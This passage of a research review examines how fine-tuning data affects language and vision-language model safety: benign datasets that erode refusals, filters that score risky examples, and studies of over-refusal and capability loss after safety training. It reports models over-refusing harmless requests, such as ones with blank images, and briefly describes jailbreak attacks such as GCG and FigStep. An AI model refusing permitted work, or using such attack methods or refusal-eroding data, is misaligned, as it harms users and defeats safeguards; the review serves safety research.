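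Most of the reduction in capability loss came from using less data. Averaged over the four cases, capability fell by 3.6 points after training on all the data, 1.3 after training on a random 5%, and 0.6 with BALIGN. For Llama on the harmless part, BALIGN beat the random sample by 3.8 points in alignment but only 0.15 in capability, about what solving one more coding problem would add to the average.

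However, the choice of pairs can matter a great deal. Selective DPO used the same number of pairs as the random sample, but it reduced Llama's capability as much as training on the full dataset did. This result is better evidence for selecting pairs carefully than BALIGN's small lead over random selection. It also suggests that a developer who selects pairs only for alignment could lose the capability benefit of a smaller dataset.

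The alignment score is weak evidence of harmlessness. It measures agreement with HH-RLHF's labels, without requiring the model to answer harmful requests. Even in the harmless part of the dataset, the preferred answer is only the less harmful of two. The score also combines the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer, which tends to favour short answers. This may be why both models started below the 50% expected from guessing. Kim and colleagues report no safety rate and no test of over-refusal.

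BALIGN isn't designed to find wrong labels either, and its first feature may even favour them. For Llama, a positive margin counts three times as much as a negative one. Suppose the model already prefers a refusal to a harmful answer by 0.4 per token. With the correct label, the margin is +0.4 and the risk, before scaling, is 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.3. If an annotator swaps the two answers, the margin becomes −0.4 and the risk falls to 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1. Based on this feature alone, BALIGN would be more likely to keep the pair with the wrong label. Developers would therefore need to check the labels before using BALIGN on safety data.

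## Removing ordinary instruction examples that weaken refusal

Wrong labels and stock refusals are faults in safety data, but ordinary data such as packing lists can also weaken refusals. Several research groups have measured this effect and built filters to find the examples that cause it.

### How harmless data weakens refusal

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) was an early report that ordinary instruction examples can weaken refusal. The researchers trained two aligned models for one pass over Alpaca, a widely used set of ordinary instructions and answers. The share of harmful answers rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama 2 7B. Dolly, a similar dataset, did slightly less damage.

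More recent models have the same weakness. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models, using five harmless datasets. In 84 of these versions, the share of harmful requests the model answered rose by at least 10 percentage points. Fine-tuning on Alpaca had this effect in all 21 LoRA runs on the seven main models. School mathematics and medical exam questions almost never had it, although mathematics raised one Olmo model's rate by 23 to 35 points. Repeating a run with a different random seed changed the rate by up to 26 points, so the result of a single run can be misleading.

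The fine-tuned models' internal activity still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones. Cao and colleagues fitted a simple classifier to each original model's activity at the end of the request, and it separated the two kinds almost perfectly in all 138 fine-tuned versions. Just before the answer began, however, the activity for harmful requests had moved towards that for harmless ones. Other abilities also seem to survive fine-tuning better than refusal does. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), training on 100 Alpaca examples raised Llama 3's attack success rate to 75.4%, while two useful abilities that the researchers tested declined much less than refusal did.

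Training settings also affect how much refusal weakens. In the 2023 experiments, higher learning rates and smaller batches generally did more damage. But *DataRx* found that higher learning rates usually gave better results on the task itself, so lowering the rate to protect refusal can hurt task performance.

### Why removing harmful content isn't enough

Even a perfect content filter would miss these examples, as Choi, Du and Li showed in *Safety-Aware Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2024). They fine-tuned Llama 2 on 3,000 BeaverTails examples, 30% of them labelled harmful, and the model then gave harmful answers to 40.9% of test requests. When they removed every example labelled harmful, the figure was still 32.0%. Their filter, SAFT, which filters out examples that cause unusual activity inside the model, lowered the figure to 29.6%.

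Mislabelled examples may explain some of the remaining 32.0%. But in a separate accuracy check, SAFT's best version caught only 59% of the examples labelled harmful, and almost half of the examples it flagged were labelled harmless. It probably did as well as filtering by the labels because some of the flagged examples labelled harmless were damaging too.

Choi and colleagues also removed the same number of examples at random, which lowered the figure from 40.9% to 37.5%. Across five mixtures of harmful and harmless data, random removal produced between a sixth and a third of SAFT's improvement, so some of the gain probably came simply from training on less data.

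Choosing training examples with a content filter can leave a model less safe than choosing them at random. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataShield*, used Llama Guard to rank the examples in Dolly by safety and trained Llama 3 8B on the top 1,000. The model then gave harmful answers to 66.8% of the plainly harmful requests in DirectHarm4, compared with 37.0% after training on 1,000 random examples. The filter did better on Alpaca, where the rate was 18.8% with its top 1,000 and 36.8% with a random 1,000.

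### Comparing internal representations

A filter can instead use the model's internal activity on an example. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (LARF; Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) first finds the layer that most affects refusal. It scales each layer's weights up and down by 10% or 20% and counts how many of 110 harmless but alarming-sounding prompts, such as ones about killing time, the model refuses. In Llama 3 8B, changing the 13th layer affected refusals the most.

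They then take 100 harmful requests and pair each one with a harmful answer and with a refusal. Averaging the activity at the chosen layer gives two reference points, u for the harmful answers and s for the refusals. If r is the activity for a fine-tuning example, its score is

cos(r, u) − cos(r, s),

where cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The filter removes the examples with the highest scores.

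Suppose the activity were only two numbers, with u = (1, 0) and s = (0, 1). A long list of party ideas at (0.8, 0.6) would score 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, and a one-line quiz answer at (0.6, 0.8) would score −0.2. The filter would remove the party ideas first, although neither example is harmful.

DataShield uses similar paired answers but also takes account of how the model already behaves. Subtracting the average activity for refusals from the average for harmful answers gives a "compliance direction" v. The score is

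(h′ − h)·v,

where h′ is the average activity over the training answer and h is the same for the answer the model would have written itself. An example therefore scores highly if its answer is more compliant than the model's own. Generating all those answers would be slow, so Zhang and colleagues approximate h with the activity at the last token of the request.

The ranking predicts which examples weaken refusal. Before this training, Llama 3 gave harmful answers to 12.8% of DirectHarm4 requests. Training on the 1,000 highest-scoring Dolly examples raised that rate to 91.0%, while training on the 1,000 lowest-scoring ones lowered it to 2.0%.

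### Removing the riskiest 20% of Alpaca and Dolly

In a more realistic test, Zhang and colleagues took 10,000 random examples from each dataset, removed the 20% with the highest scores, and fine-tuned three models on the rest. The table shows attack success rates in per cent, averaged over three sets of harmful requests.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Alpaca, all | Alpaca, filtered | Dolly, all | Dolly, filtered |
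|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 7.4 | 20.0 | 8.7 | 75.7 | 52.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.5 | 47.9 | 19.1 | 73.4 | 34.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.9 | 54.9 | 16.8 | 79.4 | 45.6 |

Filtering improved safety in all six cases but never restored it to its original level. After training on filtered Dolly, the models still answered between a third and a half of the harmful requests. A developer who needs a safe model would have to take further measures or use a different dataset.

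The damage to safety also depends heavily on the model. Alpaca nearly tripled Llama 3's attack success rate, so Zhang and colleagues are a little generous in describing the model as having no obvious loss of safety. Still, the increase was small compared with Qwen2.5's 46-point rise.

The experiment has no control that removes examples at random. GradSafe, an older filter, gives a rough substitute because it ranked Alpaca's examples almost backwards for Llama 3.1. The 1,000 examples it rated riskiest led to an attack success rate of 9.0% on DirectHarm4, and the 1,000 it rated safest led to 43.0%. Removing the 20% it rated riskiest still lowered the average attack success rate in the table from 47.9% to 44.7%. A smaller dataset, or chance, might explain about 3 points of DataShield's 29-point reduction in that case.

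Two other weaknesses matter more. Zhang and colleagues report no capability or over-refusal scores, so the models trained on filtered data may have become less useful. The published results also seem to contain a copying error. On all three tests, the figures for Qwen2.5 trained on unfiltered Dolly match, to two decimal places, those for Llama 3 with another filter, so at least one of the two rows is probably wrong. Each setting has only one result. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) notes that high computing costs usually limit researchers to a single run.

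Li and colleagues compared LARF with random removal by discarding 2,000 of 10,000 examples from datasets of coding, medical questions and mathematics, then training three models on each. Compared with random removal, LARF lowered the attack success rate by 4 to 6 points for coding, 0.5 to 5 points for medicine, and less than a point for mathematics. Task scores differed by less than 0.7 points in all nine comparisons, so choosing examples with LARF caused no measurable loss in task performance. The safety gains were much smaller than DataShield's.

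### Comparing training updates

A more direct approach is to estimate how training on an example would change the model. Let ℓ(z) be the loss on example z, which falls as the model gives the training answer more probability. Training takes a small step against its gradient, ∇ℓ(z). He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, estimated how this step affects the loss on a harmful answer z′:

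change in ℓ(z′) ≈ −η ∇ℓ(z)·∇ℓ(z′),

where η is the learning rate. If the dot product is positive, training on z makes the harmful answer more likely.

In a hypothetical model with two weights, the loss gradient might be (3, 1) for a bulleted list and (2, 1) for a harmful answer. The dot product is 7, so at a learning rate of 0.01, one training step on the list lowers the loss on the harmful answer by about 0.07. An algebra problem with the gradient (−1, 2) has a dot product of 0 with the harmful answer's gradient, so training on it has no effect on that loss.

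He et al. ranked Alpaca examples by their similarity to harmful answers minus their similarity to refusals of the same requests. Llama 2 7B answered 66.5% of harmful requests after training on the 100 highest-ranked examples, compared with 13.0% after training on 100 random ones. The ranking needed the subtraction, because without it the lowest-ranked examples did as much damage as the highest-ranked ones.

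The small effects of many examples may also add up. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tracked the weights of Qwen3 8B while it trained on Dolly. The weights drifted steadily in the direction that training on harmful answers would have moved them. Safety declined slowly at first and then collapsed. If this pattern is common, removing the worst examples could help a lot by stopping the drift before safety collapses.

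### SafeTulu

Computing gradients takes a lot of processing, so earlier studies used small datasets. Reddy and colleagues reduced the computation enough to cover all 939,343 examples in Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning dataset. They computed gradients with a very small model, Qwen3 0.6B, using only its last four blocks of layers, and compressed the gradient for each layer to 64 numbers. This took about an hour on eight GPUs. They did the same for 43,469 unsafe answers from PKU-SafeRLHF, grouped those into clusters, and scored each Tulu example by its similarity to the nearest cluster. They then removed the highest-scoring 20% to create SafeTulu.

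They fine-tuned four models three times each on the full data, on a random 80%, and on SafeTulu. The cells give the average percentages in that order. The GCG attack adds an optimised string of characters to a harmful request, while ActorBreaker works towards the request over several innocent-looking turns. Lower is better in the first three rows.

| Test | Qwen3 1.7B | Llama 3.2 1B | Olmo 2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B |
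|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG attacks | 47.7 / 52.0 / 37.0 | 38.0 / 40.0 / 30.3 | 48.3 / 48.0 / 41.3 | 11.7 / 9.7 / 7.0 |
| ActorBreaker attacks | 43.0 / 41.7 / 36.3 | 42.7 / 43.3 / 39.7 | 47.0 / 46.0 / 43.3 | 41.7 / 43.7 / 37.7 |
| Over-refusal (OR-Bench) | 65.3 / 69.7 / 65.1 | 70.9 / 61.6 / 67.1 | 49.5 / 47.7 / 51.1 | 68.6 / 63.8 / 66.5 |
| General knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 19.8 / 21.3 / 22.4 | 15.3 / 15.4 / 15.8 | 14.4 / 14.3 / 13.6 | 29.3 / 31.1 / 31.6 |
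| Following instructions (IFEval) | 37.2 / 45.2 / 46.1 | 43.8 / 44.2 / 43.4 | 38.0 / 39.5 / 38.0 | 66.9 / 65.7 / 66.1 |
| Coding (MBPP) | 37.8 / 40.4 / 40.2 | 24.9 / 23.7 / 25.6 | 12.7 / 8.5 / 12.7 | 55.3 / 55.4 / 55.2 |
| Mathematics (GSM8K) | 52.6 / 52.8 / 58.1 | 33.4 / 31.9 / 32.6 | 35.2 / 36.4 / 36.7 | 68.5 / 68.3 / 67.5 |
| Mathematics (MATH-500) | 26.3 / 31.2 / 32.7 | 14.3 / 15.2 / 14.7 | 9.9 / 7.7 / 9.1 | 40.0 / 41.0 / 41.7 |
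| Medicine (MedQA) | 24.1 / 28.1 / 27.1 | 19.3 / 21.4 / 19.8 | 22.6 / 22.4 / 23.0 | 45.1 / 45.6 / 45.9 |

SafeTulu lowered the success of both attacks on every model, by 3 to 11 points compared with the full data. Random removal had no consistent effect, so the improvement depended on which examples were removed. Over-refusal hardly changed, so the models didn't become safer just by refusing more of everything. Removing the 20% of examples whose text a Qwen3 8B judge scored worst had little effect on the three small models. It lowered GCG success by at most 2 points and raised it for Llama 3.2.

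The capability results are encouraging but limited. The best evidence comes from Llama 3.1 8B, whose six scores changed by between −1.0 and +2.3 points. Qwen's gains look larger, but its results on the full data varied widely between runs, and random removal produced some of the same gains. The three small models' medical scores are close to guessing, so they cannot be used to tell whether the filter removed useful medical knowledge.

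Removing more data undid the benefit. For Llama 3.2 1B, the success rate of GCG attacks fell from 38.0% with nothing removed to 30.3% with 20% removed, then rose to 39.0% with 40% removed. Reddy and colleagues suggest that the filter had already removed the damaging examples and started to remove ones that support safety. That seems likely, because even when removing 20% of the data, the filter removed about 40% of the examples from WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix, the two main sources of safety data in Tulu 3.

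### Which examples the filters removed

The filter removed a WildJailbreak example containing a stock refusal, "I'm sorry, but I can't fulfill this request." It kept a longer refusal to help with dogfighting that suggested legal ways to spend time with dogs. This fits the evidence that formulaic refusals are poor training examples, but the filter may also have responded to the topic. A refusal to discuss a crime shares its topic with the unsafe reference answers, and Reddy and colleagues didn't subtract similarity to refusals.

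Among the ordinary examples, the filter tended to remove short, direct tasks. It removed requests to write a simple Python function 1.74 times as often as other examples from the same source, and more often kept problems that needed calculus. It also tended to remove arithmetic word problems, such as working out a person's age when her cherry tree blooms, and mathematics solutions in which the model's code crashed. Reddy and colleagues suggest that direct answers may teach a model a general habit of complying immediately, but they stress that these are only correlations.

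English conversations were also more likely to be removed than those in other languages. This is surprising if non-English fine-tuning is more dangerous, though *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that the effect of each language varies between models. A simpler explanation is that the unsafe reference answers are in English, so English examples produce gradients more similar to theirs.

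LARF and DataShield flagged somewhat different examples. Of the 1,000 Alpaca examples that LARF ranked riskiest for Llama 3, 516 had point-by-point answers, compared with 276 in an average thousand, and their answers were about two and a half times as long as usual. DataShield also rated long answers as riskier, especially answers to open-ended questions and brainstorming requests, and rated classification and fact-finding tasks as safe. A few of its riskiest examples were questionable, such as advice on faking a fever to miss school.

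SafeTulu's filter showed no such preference for length, and in about half of the main sources it removed clearly shorter examples. The methods may cause some of this disagreement. He and colleagues found that gradient scores are biased towards short answers unless researchers correct for it. Nobody has yet removed just one suspect kind of example, such as the crashed code, and retrained a model to see whether it becomes safer. Reddy and colleagues' published data would allow this test.

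## Capability losses in models that handle images and sound

Training on ordinary data can weaken a text model's refusals. In models that also take images as input, researchers have more often measured the damage that training on refusals does to ordinary abilities.

Much of the evidence involves VLGuard, a safety dataset for models that take images and text together. It has about 2,000 unsafe examples and 1,000 harmless ones, and most of its answers to the unsafe examples are short refusals that begin with "I'm sorry". *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* introduced the dataset in 2024. In later measurements, the average loss of general capability after fine-tuning on VLGuard ranged from under 2 points to 61, depending on the model.

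### Larger losses on tests with more images

In *Rethinking Bottlenecks in Safety Fine-Tuning of Vision Language Models*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2025) trained three models on VLGuard and, separately, on text-only safety examples from PKU-SafeRLHF. They measured general capability on MMStar (one image per question), MMMU (some questions with one image, some with several) and part of MMT-Bench (several images per question). Each cell gives the percentage-point changes in score on these tests, in that order. The last column is for a version of VLGuard with rewritten answers.

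| Model | Text-only data | VLGuard | VLGuard, rewritten answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.5 13B | −1.9 / −0.3 / −4.1 | −3.1 / −3.4 / −5.5 | −1.7 / −0.8 / −3.0 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | −1.6 / −1.3 / −0.1 | −7.1 / −9.4 / −17.1 | −1.0 / −6.3 / −1.2 |
| InternVL2.5 8B | −2.4 / −0.3 / −1.6 | −1.1 / −1.7 / −2.0 | −0.9 / −1.4 / −1.0 |

Ding and colleagues report an average loss of 1% from text-only training, although the nine changes in their table average 1.5 points. Training on VLGuard lowered scores by 5.6 points on average. The often-quoted loss of 17.11 points comes from one model on one test, and InternVL's scores fell about as much with the text-only data as with VLGuard.

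In all three models, the loss from VLGuard grew with the number of images in the test. The three tests also differ in subject and difficulty, so the number of images may not be the cause. Asking the same questions with extra blank images would be a better test.

Text-only training reduced capability less than VLGuard did, partly because it gave less protection against jailbreaks. On FigStep, a jailbreak test that puts the harmful request into a picture of text, VLGuard cut the attack success rate to 0% for every model. After text-only training, the rate was 3.6% for LLaVA and 18.8% for Qwen2-VL, and for InternVL it only fell from 38.8% to 30.6%.

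### Refusing a blank picture

Ding and colleagues found that most of the VLGuard models' wrong answers began with "I'm sorry". They suspected that the models had learned to associate images with refusing, much as text models trained on stock refusals learn to refuse harmless requests.

They tested this with MSSBench, a set of harmless-sounding requests that are safe with one image and unsafe with another. An invented example is "How do I practise handstands here?" with a photo of either a gym or a cliff edge. Using only the safe cases, they gave the models each request with its own image, with a plain white image, and with no image. The table shows how often the models refused.

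| Model after VLGuard | Matching image | White image | No image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 32.6% | 42.2% | 17.6% |
| InternVL2.5 8B | 42.5% | 48.7% | 38.0% |

Before this training, both models had handled more than 99% of the safe cases correctly. A white image contains no information about danger, so the results for Qwen2-VL are good evidence that the mere presence of an image triggers refusals. The evidence from InternVL is weaker because that model refused 38% of the requests without any image, so most of its over-refusal did not depend on images.

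Over-refusal also doesn't fully explain the lost capability. InternVL refused more of the safe MSSBench requests than Qwen2-VL did, yet it lost at most 2 points on the general tests. These requests are closer to safety topics than ordinary test questions, so a model may refuse many of them and still answer questions about charts or diagrams.

### Rewriting the answers

The rewritten version of VLGuard keeps the same images and requests, so it isolates the effect of answer quality fairly well. Ding and colleagues had a larger model, InternVL2.5 78B, briefly explain why each unsafe input was unsafe and then give a safe response. The average capability loss fell from 5.6 points to 1.9, and the attack success rate on FigStep stayed below 1%. As with the rewritten text refusals, a developer could avoid most of the loss without discarding any requests.

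The rewritten answers didn't clearly make the models better at recognising danger. With the original answers, InternVL handled 63.3% of MSSBench's safe cases and 60.3% of its unsafe cases correctly, an average of 61.8%. With the rewritten answers, it was less cautious in both kinds of case and handled 88.3% of the safe ones and 35.4% of the unsafe ones correctly, an average of 61.9%. Qwen2-VL's average fell from 63.2% to 57.1%.

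Ding and colleagues then built a new dataset, Multi-Image Safety, with two images per request. In one test case, images of a camera and a bedroom are each harmless but together suggest secret filming. The dataset has 4,000 unsafe training examples with written-out reasoning, and their method, MIRage, fine-tunes a model on these and 500 general examples. MIRage raised InternVL's average over five general tests from 60.5 to 61.3, while fine-tuning on the rewritten VLGuard and the same 500 general examples lowered it to 60.1. Nearly half of MIRage's lead over the rewritten VLGuard came from one multi-image test, MuirBench, so practice with several images may explain part of the lead.

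On the paper's own two-image test, MIRage cut InternVL's attack success rate from over 80% to about 0.2%, although the training and test examples came from the same pipeline. On MSSBench, the trained model handled 40.0% of the unsafe cases correctly, up from 3.0% before any safety training, but its accuracy on the safe cases fell from 99.7% to 87.7%. The paper describes the method as preserving general capabilities "without any trade-offs". That is consistent with the results on the five general tests, but the 12-point loss on safe requests is a real drawback for users.

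### A much larger collapse in reasoning models

VLGuard did far more damage when Rong, Huang and colleagues (2025) applied it to two reasoning models in *SafeGRPO*. The other dataset they tested, Think-in-Safety, includes written reasoning about safety. They measured over-refusal on MOSSBench, a set of harmless requests that look dangerous because of their wording or their image.

The table gives results for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. The safety score is a judge's average mark on three jailbreak tests, scaled to 100, so it isn't the percentage of responses that were safe. General capability is the average score on five tests of image understanding and reasoning.

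| Training | Safety score | Harmless requests refused | General capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.3 | 21.0% | 78.0 |
| VLGuard | 97.0 | 95.0% | 16.9 |
| Think-in-Safety | 97.7 | 64.0% | 52.0 |
| SafeGRPO | 99.0 | 20.0% | 78.8 |

The 4-billion-parameter model followed the same pattern. It lost 59.7 points of capability with VLGuard and 17.5 with Think-in-Safety.

After training on VLGuard, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 19.2% on POPE, which asks yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a picture. Guessing would score about 50%, so lost knowledge can't explain most of the decline. Rong and colleagues attribute it partly to the trained models no longer giving answers in the format the scoring expects, and partly to overfitting to the safety data. Given the MOSSBench result, refusals probably contributed too, but the paper doesn't give separate counts of refusals, badly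 formatted answers and mistakes.

The uneven results for Think-in-Safety also suggest a formatting problem, since real damage to the models' vision or reasoning would probably have lowered their scores more consistently. The larger model lost 52 points on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, but only 1 point on MathVista, which tests mathematics with images. The smaller model lost 10 points on ScienceQA and 54 on POPE.

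The MOSSBench figures may be somewhat too high. The judge is instructed to count phrases such as "unfortunately" as signs of refusal, so it could mark a cautious but helpful answer as a refusal. This is a greater concern for Think-in-Safety, which teaches models to discuss safety, than for VLGuard.

SafeGRPO, their own method, avoids the loss by using reinforcement learning. The model labels the image, the text and their combination as safe or unsafe, then answers or refuses. Its reward is

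F × (0.5 × T + 0.5 × B),

where F is 1 if the output has the required format and 0 otherwise, T scores the labels, and B is 1 if the model correctly judges the combination and then responds accordingly. If the label for the combination is wrong, T is 0. If it is right, T is 0.5 plus 0.25 for each of the other two labels that is right. Suppose a harmless photo and a harmless-sounding question together amount to a request for help with stalking. A model that wrongly calls the photo unsafe, labels the rest correctly and refuses gets 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.875. A model that calls the combination safe gets nothing, and so does one that breaks the format.

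The roughly 3,000 training examples come mostly from VLGuard and SPA-VL, another image safety dataset. Rong and colleagues found the original labels inconsistent, so they had GPT-5 rescore every example for safety from 0 to 10. They discarded examples with scores of 4 to 6 or uncertain ratings. This is quality filtering, but they didn't train on the unfiltered examples for comparison, so the change from supervised fine-tuning to reinforcement learning could explain the whole difference from VLGuard.

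### Preference pairs for images

Losses from preference training have been much smaller. In *ContraSafe-VL*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared five sets of preference pairs on three models. Each table cell gives the average safety rate on eight tests, then average capability on three. All five preference runs started from the first stage, which was supervised fine-tuning on 20,000 ContraSafe-VL examples.

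| Training | Qwen2-VL 7B | InternVL3.5 8B | Qwen3-VL 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.5 / 46.9 | 80.8 / 56.8 | 92.0 / 66.3 |
| First stage only | 87.1 / 46.7 | 89.0 / 55.5 | 90.5 / 64.6 |
| RLHF-V | 87.2 / 46.1 | 89.4 / 55.9 | 90.2 / 63.8 |
| MM-RLHF | 95.5 / 46.4 | 93.9 / 56.0 | 93.0 / 62.3 |
| SPA-VL | 93.8 / 45.7 | 94.6 / 54.9 | 95.3 / 62.3 |
| Safe RLHF-V | 93.7 / 46.4 | 96.1 / 55.3 | 94.8 / 63.3 |
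| ContraSafe-VL | 96.9 / 46.0 | 96.9 / 57.6 | 96.4 / 65.7 |

No dataset lowered average capability by more than 4 points, but MM-RLHF lowered Qwen3-VL's score on MathVision, a set of mathematics problems with images, from 55.2 to 44.5. The model's scores on the other two tests barely changed.

ContraSafe-VL includes 10,115 pairs in which the same question appears with two images, one that makes it safe and one that makes it unsafe. Wu and colleagues kept a pair only if a majority vote of three judge models gave its two versions opposite labels. Besides the usual preference training, they trained the model to assign an answer a higher probability with its own image than with the other one. Models trained on the other datasets didn't get this extra training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of data quality.

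They also varied the amount of data. Increasing the number of examples from 1,000 to 20,000 raised average safety from 87.9% to 95.9% and over-refusal from 4.1% to 8.9%. With all 53,101 examples, safety was 96.9% and over-refusal fell to 6.3%. Nearly half of the dataset is safe requests, so adding more of it doesn't simply teach the model to refuse.

### Refusing to point

A newer problem concerns models that answer with a location in the image instead of words. A robot or a program that controls a computer can act on such an answer directly. Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, wrote 15,401 harmful requests in two forms, one to be answered in words and the other with a point or box on the image (known as grounding). One request is for the area of a room where someone could inject drugs unnoticed by staff. Five recent models refused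 less often when asked to point, by an average of 31 to 59 percentage points depending on the type of harm.

Shayegani and colleagues trained two of these models on small mixtures of data. The mixture for Qwen3-VL 8B contained 120 refusals, 1,400 harmless requests with helpful answers and 1,548 ordinary pointing tasks. The model itself wrote the answers to the harmless requests, and a judge discarded any that were refusals or mistakes.

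| Test | Qwen3-VL 8B before | After | VisionReasoner 7B before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful pointing requests refused (VLSU) | 9.7 | 96.5 | 3.9 | 97.4 |
| Same requests as questions, refused | 78.0 | 92.9 | 41.0 | 94.8 |
| Harmful robot requests refused, pointing (Asimov-2.0) | 4.9 | 68.9 | 3.0 | 85.4 |
| Harmless requests refused (MOSSBench) | 15.3 | 24.7 | 2.3 | 13.0 |
| Pointing accuracy (PointArena) | 65.5 | 65.4 | 62.4 | 64.1 |

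The robot requests are the most demanding safety test because the training data had nothing like them. Pointing accuracy held up on PointArena, but that is the only capability test, so the results don't show whether the models got worse at mathematics or at reading charts.

The paper calls the rise on MOSSBench modest and compares it with the rise from 21% to 95% that Rong and colleagues found after VLGuard. The comparison is loose because the two studies used different versions of Qwen3-VL and different judges. VisionReasoner's over-refusal also rose more than fivefold, from a very low level.

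The experiments that left out parts of the Qwen3-VL mixture are more informative about data. The first column of figures covers harmful pointing requests, and the next two cover harmless ones.

| Training data | Harmful refused (VLSU) | Harmless pointing refused (VLSU) | Harmless questions refused (MOSSBench) | Pointing accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full mixture | 96.5 | 3.7 | 24.7 | 65.4 |
| No harmless requests | 99.8 | 68.0 | 91.3 | 65.1 |
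| No ordinary pointing tasks | 96.1 | 5.3 | 26.3 | 66.7 |
| No safety data in pointing form | 1.8 | 1.0 | 27.3 | 65.9 |
| No safety data in question form | 94.2 | 4.3 | 55.0 | 68.2 |

Without the harmless requests, just 120 refusals among 1,668 examples raised over-refusal on MOSSBench to 91.3%, close to the VLGuard result. Pointing accuracy didn't change, so a developer who checked only that score wouldn't notice that the model refuses nearly everything that looks sensitive.

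After training with safety data only in question form, which included just 20 refusals, the model refused more harmful questions but fewer harmful pointing requests than before. Refusals in pointing form did carry over to questions. A filter that scores each example separately could easily discard most of the examples in one form, because it doesn't check the balance between the two.

The format of a refusal also affected capability. When Shayegani and colleagues removed every example with real coordinates, pointing accuracy fell to 6.7% if the refusals were plain sentences, but only to 52.5% if they kept the usual format and gave dummy coordinates in a corner of the image. Both versions still refused nearly all harmless pointing requests in the safety tests. The difference in accuracy supports Rong and colleagues' explanation for VLGuard, that refusals in a different format can make a model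 stop using the format its other tasks need.

### Separate labels for images and captions

Wrong labels also affect image search and image generation. Many of these systems use CLIP, a pair of encoders that turn images and text into lists of numbers, with similar lists for a picture and its matching caption. To make CLIP safer, researchers train it to give an unsafe caption or image nearly the same numbers as a safe counterpart. An image generator that uses the retrained CLIP then tends to produce the safe version.

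Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026) built 195,000 training examples for *ShieldCLIP*. Each has a real photo and caption, a rewritten caption meant to be unsafe, and an image generated from the rewritten caption. Their earlier method, Safe-CLIP, treated every generated caption and image as unsafe, but a caption about fraud may produce a picture of an ordinary office. When they labelled captions and images separately, only 52.3% of the generated pairs were unsafe in both parts. Just one part was unsafe in 38.9% of pairs, and neither was in 8.8%. The new labels also contain errors, since people who checked 1,000 pairs agreed with 86% of the text labels and 81% of the image labels.

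If E is the encoder being trained, E₀ the original encoder, x a generated item and s its real, safe counterpart, the main part of the training increases

cos(E(x), E₀(s)) if x is unsafe, and cos(E(x), E₀(x)) if x is safe.

With the blanket label, training would move the office picture towards the real photo it is paired with, even though the picture is harmless. Giving the picture its own label keeps it where it was.

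Poppi and colleagues compared these labels with blanket ones on the same data. The first two columns show how often an unsafe query retrieved a harmful result from a mixed collection. The last two show how often the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced a harmful image from prompts in the researchers' own dataset and in I2P, a public set of prompts that tend to produce such images.

| Labels | Text query, harmful image | Image query, harmful text | Harmful images, own prompts | Harmful images, I2P |
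|---|---|---|---|---|
| All generated items unsafe | 14.1% | 26.6% | 1.8% | 6.7% |
| Both parts unsafe if either is | 11.8% | 28.3% | 1.4% | 6.2% |
| Separate labels | 3.5% | 20.8% | 1.0% | 3.5% |

Precise labels made the encoder safer than blanket labels did on every measure. This is a little surprising, because blanket labels push more content towards safe counterparts. Poppi and colleagues suggest that blanket labels give the model conflicting signals. The labels also determine which parts of the training objective apply, so the experiment tests the labels and the objective together. The harmless items were relabelled rather than discarded, which let the model learn from them.

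This experiment doesn't include image quality, which they measured separately for the finished methods. The usual measure is the Fréchet inception distance (FID). An image-recognition network describes each real and each generated image with a list of numbers, and FID compares the averages and the spread of the two groups. With a single number per image, it would be

(μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)²,

where μ is a group's average and σ its standard deviation. If real images average 5 with a standard deviation of 2, and generated ones average 6 with a standard deviation of 1, the FID is 1 + 1 = 2. Lower is better. FID compares whole groups, so it doesn't show whether a picture matches its prompt. For that, they used the cosine similarity between CLIP's numbers for the prompt and for the image, where higher is better. They calculated both from 30,000 harmless captions.

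| Method, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Harmful images, I2P | FID | Text match |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 38.1% | 14.7 | 0.266 |
| Safe-CLIP | 21.8% | 15.7 | 0.259 |
| SafeR-CLIP | 16.8% | 25.4 | 0.228 |
| AlignGuard | 11.4% | 20.9 | 0.254 |
| ShieldCLIP | 3.5% | 17.8 | 0.255 |

ShieldCLIP produced by far the fewest harmful images, but Safe-CLIP kept slightly better image quality. The same was true with a newer generator, SDXL, where FID rose from 13.0 to 17.4 with ShieldCLIP and to 16.5 with Safe-CLIP. The classifiers that counted harmful images had also labelled the training data, but a different classifier, LlavaGuard, gave the same ranking.

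Part of the difference in image quality comes from the settings. When Poppi and colleagues put more weight on preserving the original encoder, ShieldCLIP's FID was 15.1, better than Safe-CLIP's, and it still produced fewer harmful images from their own prompts (3.3% against 6.1%). However, Safe-CLIP's rate of harmful images was only 1.3% when they retrained it on the new dataset, and they give no FID for that version. It is therefore hard to tell how much of ShieldCLIP's advantage at equal quality comes from the labels.

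ShieldCLIP lost little of CLIP's ability to recognise images. Average accuracy on six recognition tests was 80.2% for the original CLIP, 78.6% for ShieldCLIP and 73.4% for Safe-CLIP. ShieldCLIP's largest loss was on pictures of food, where accuracy fell from 88.1% to 79.5%.

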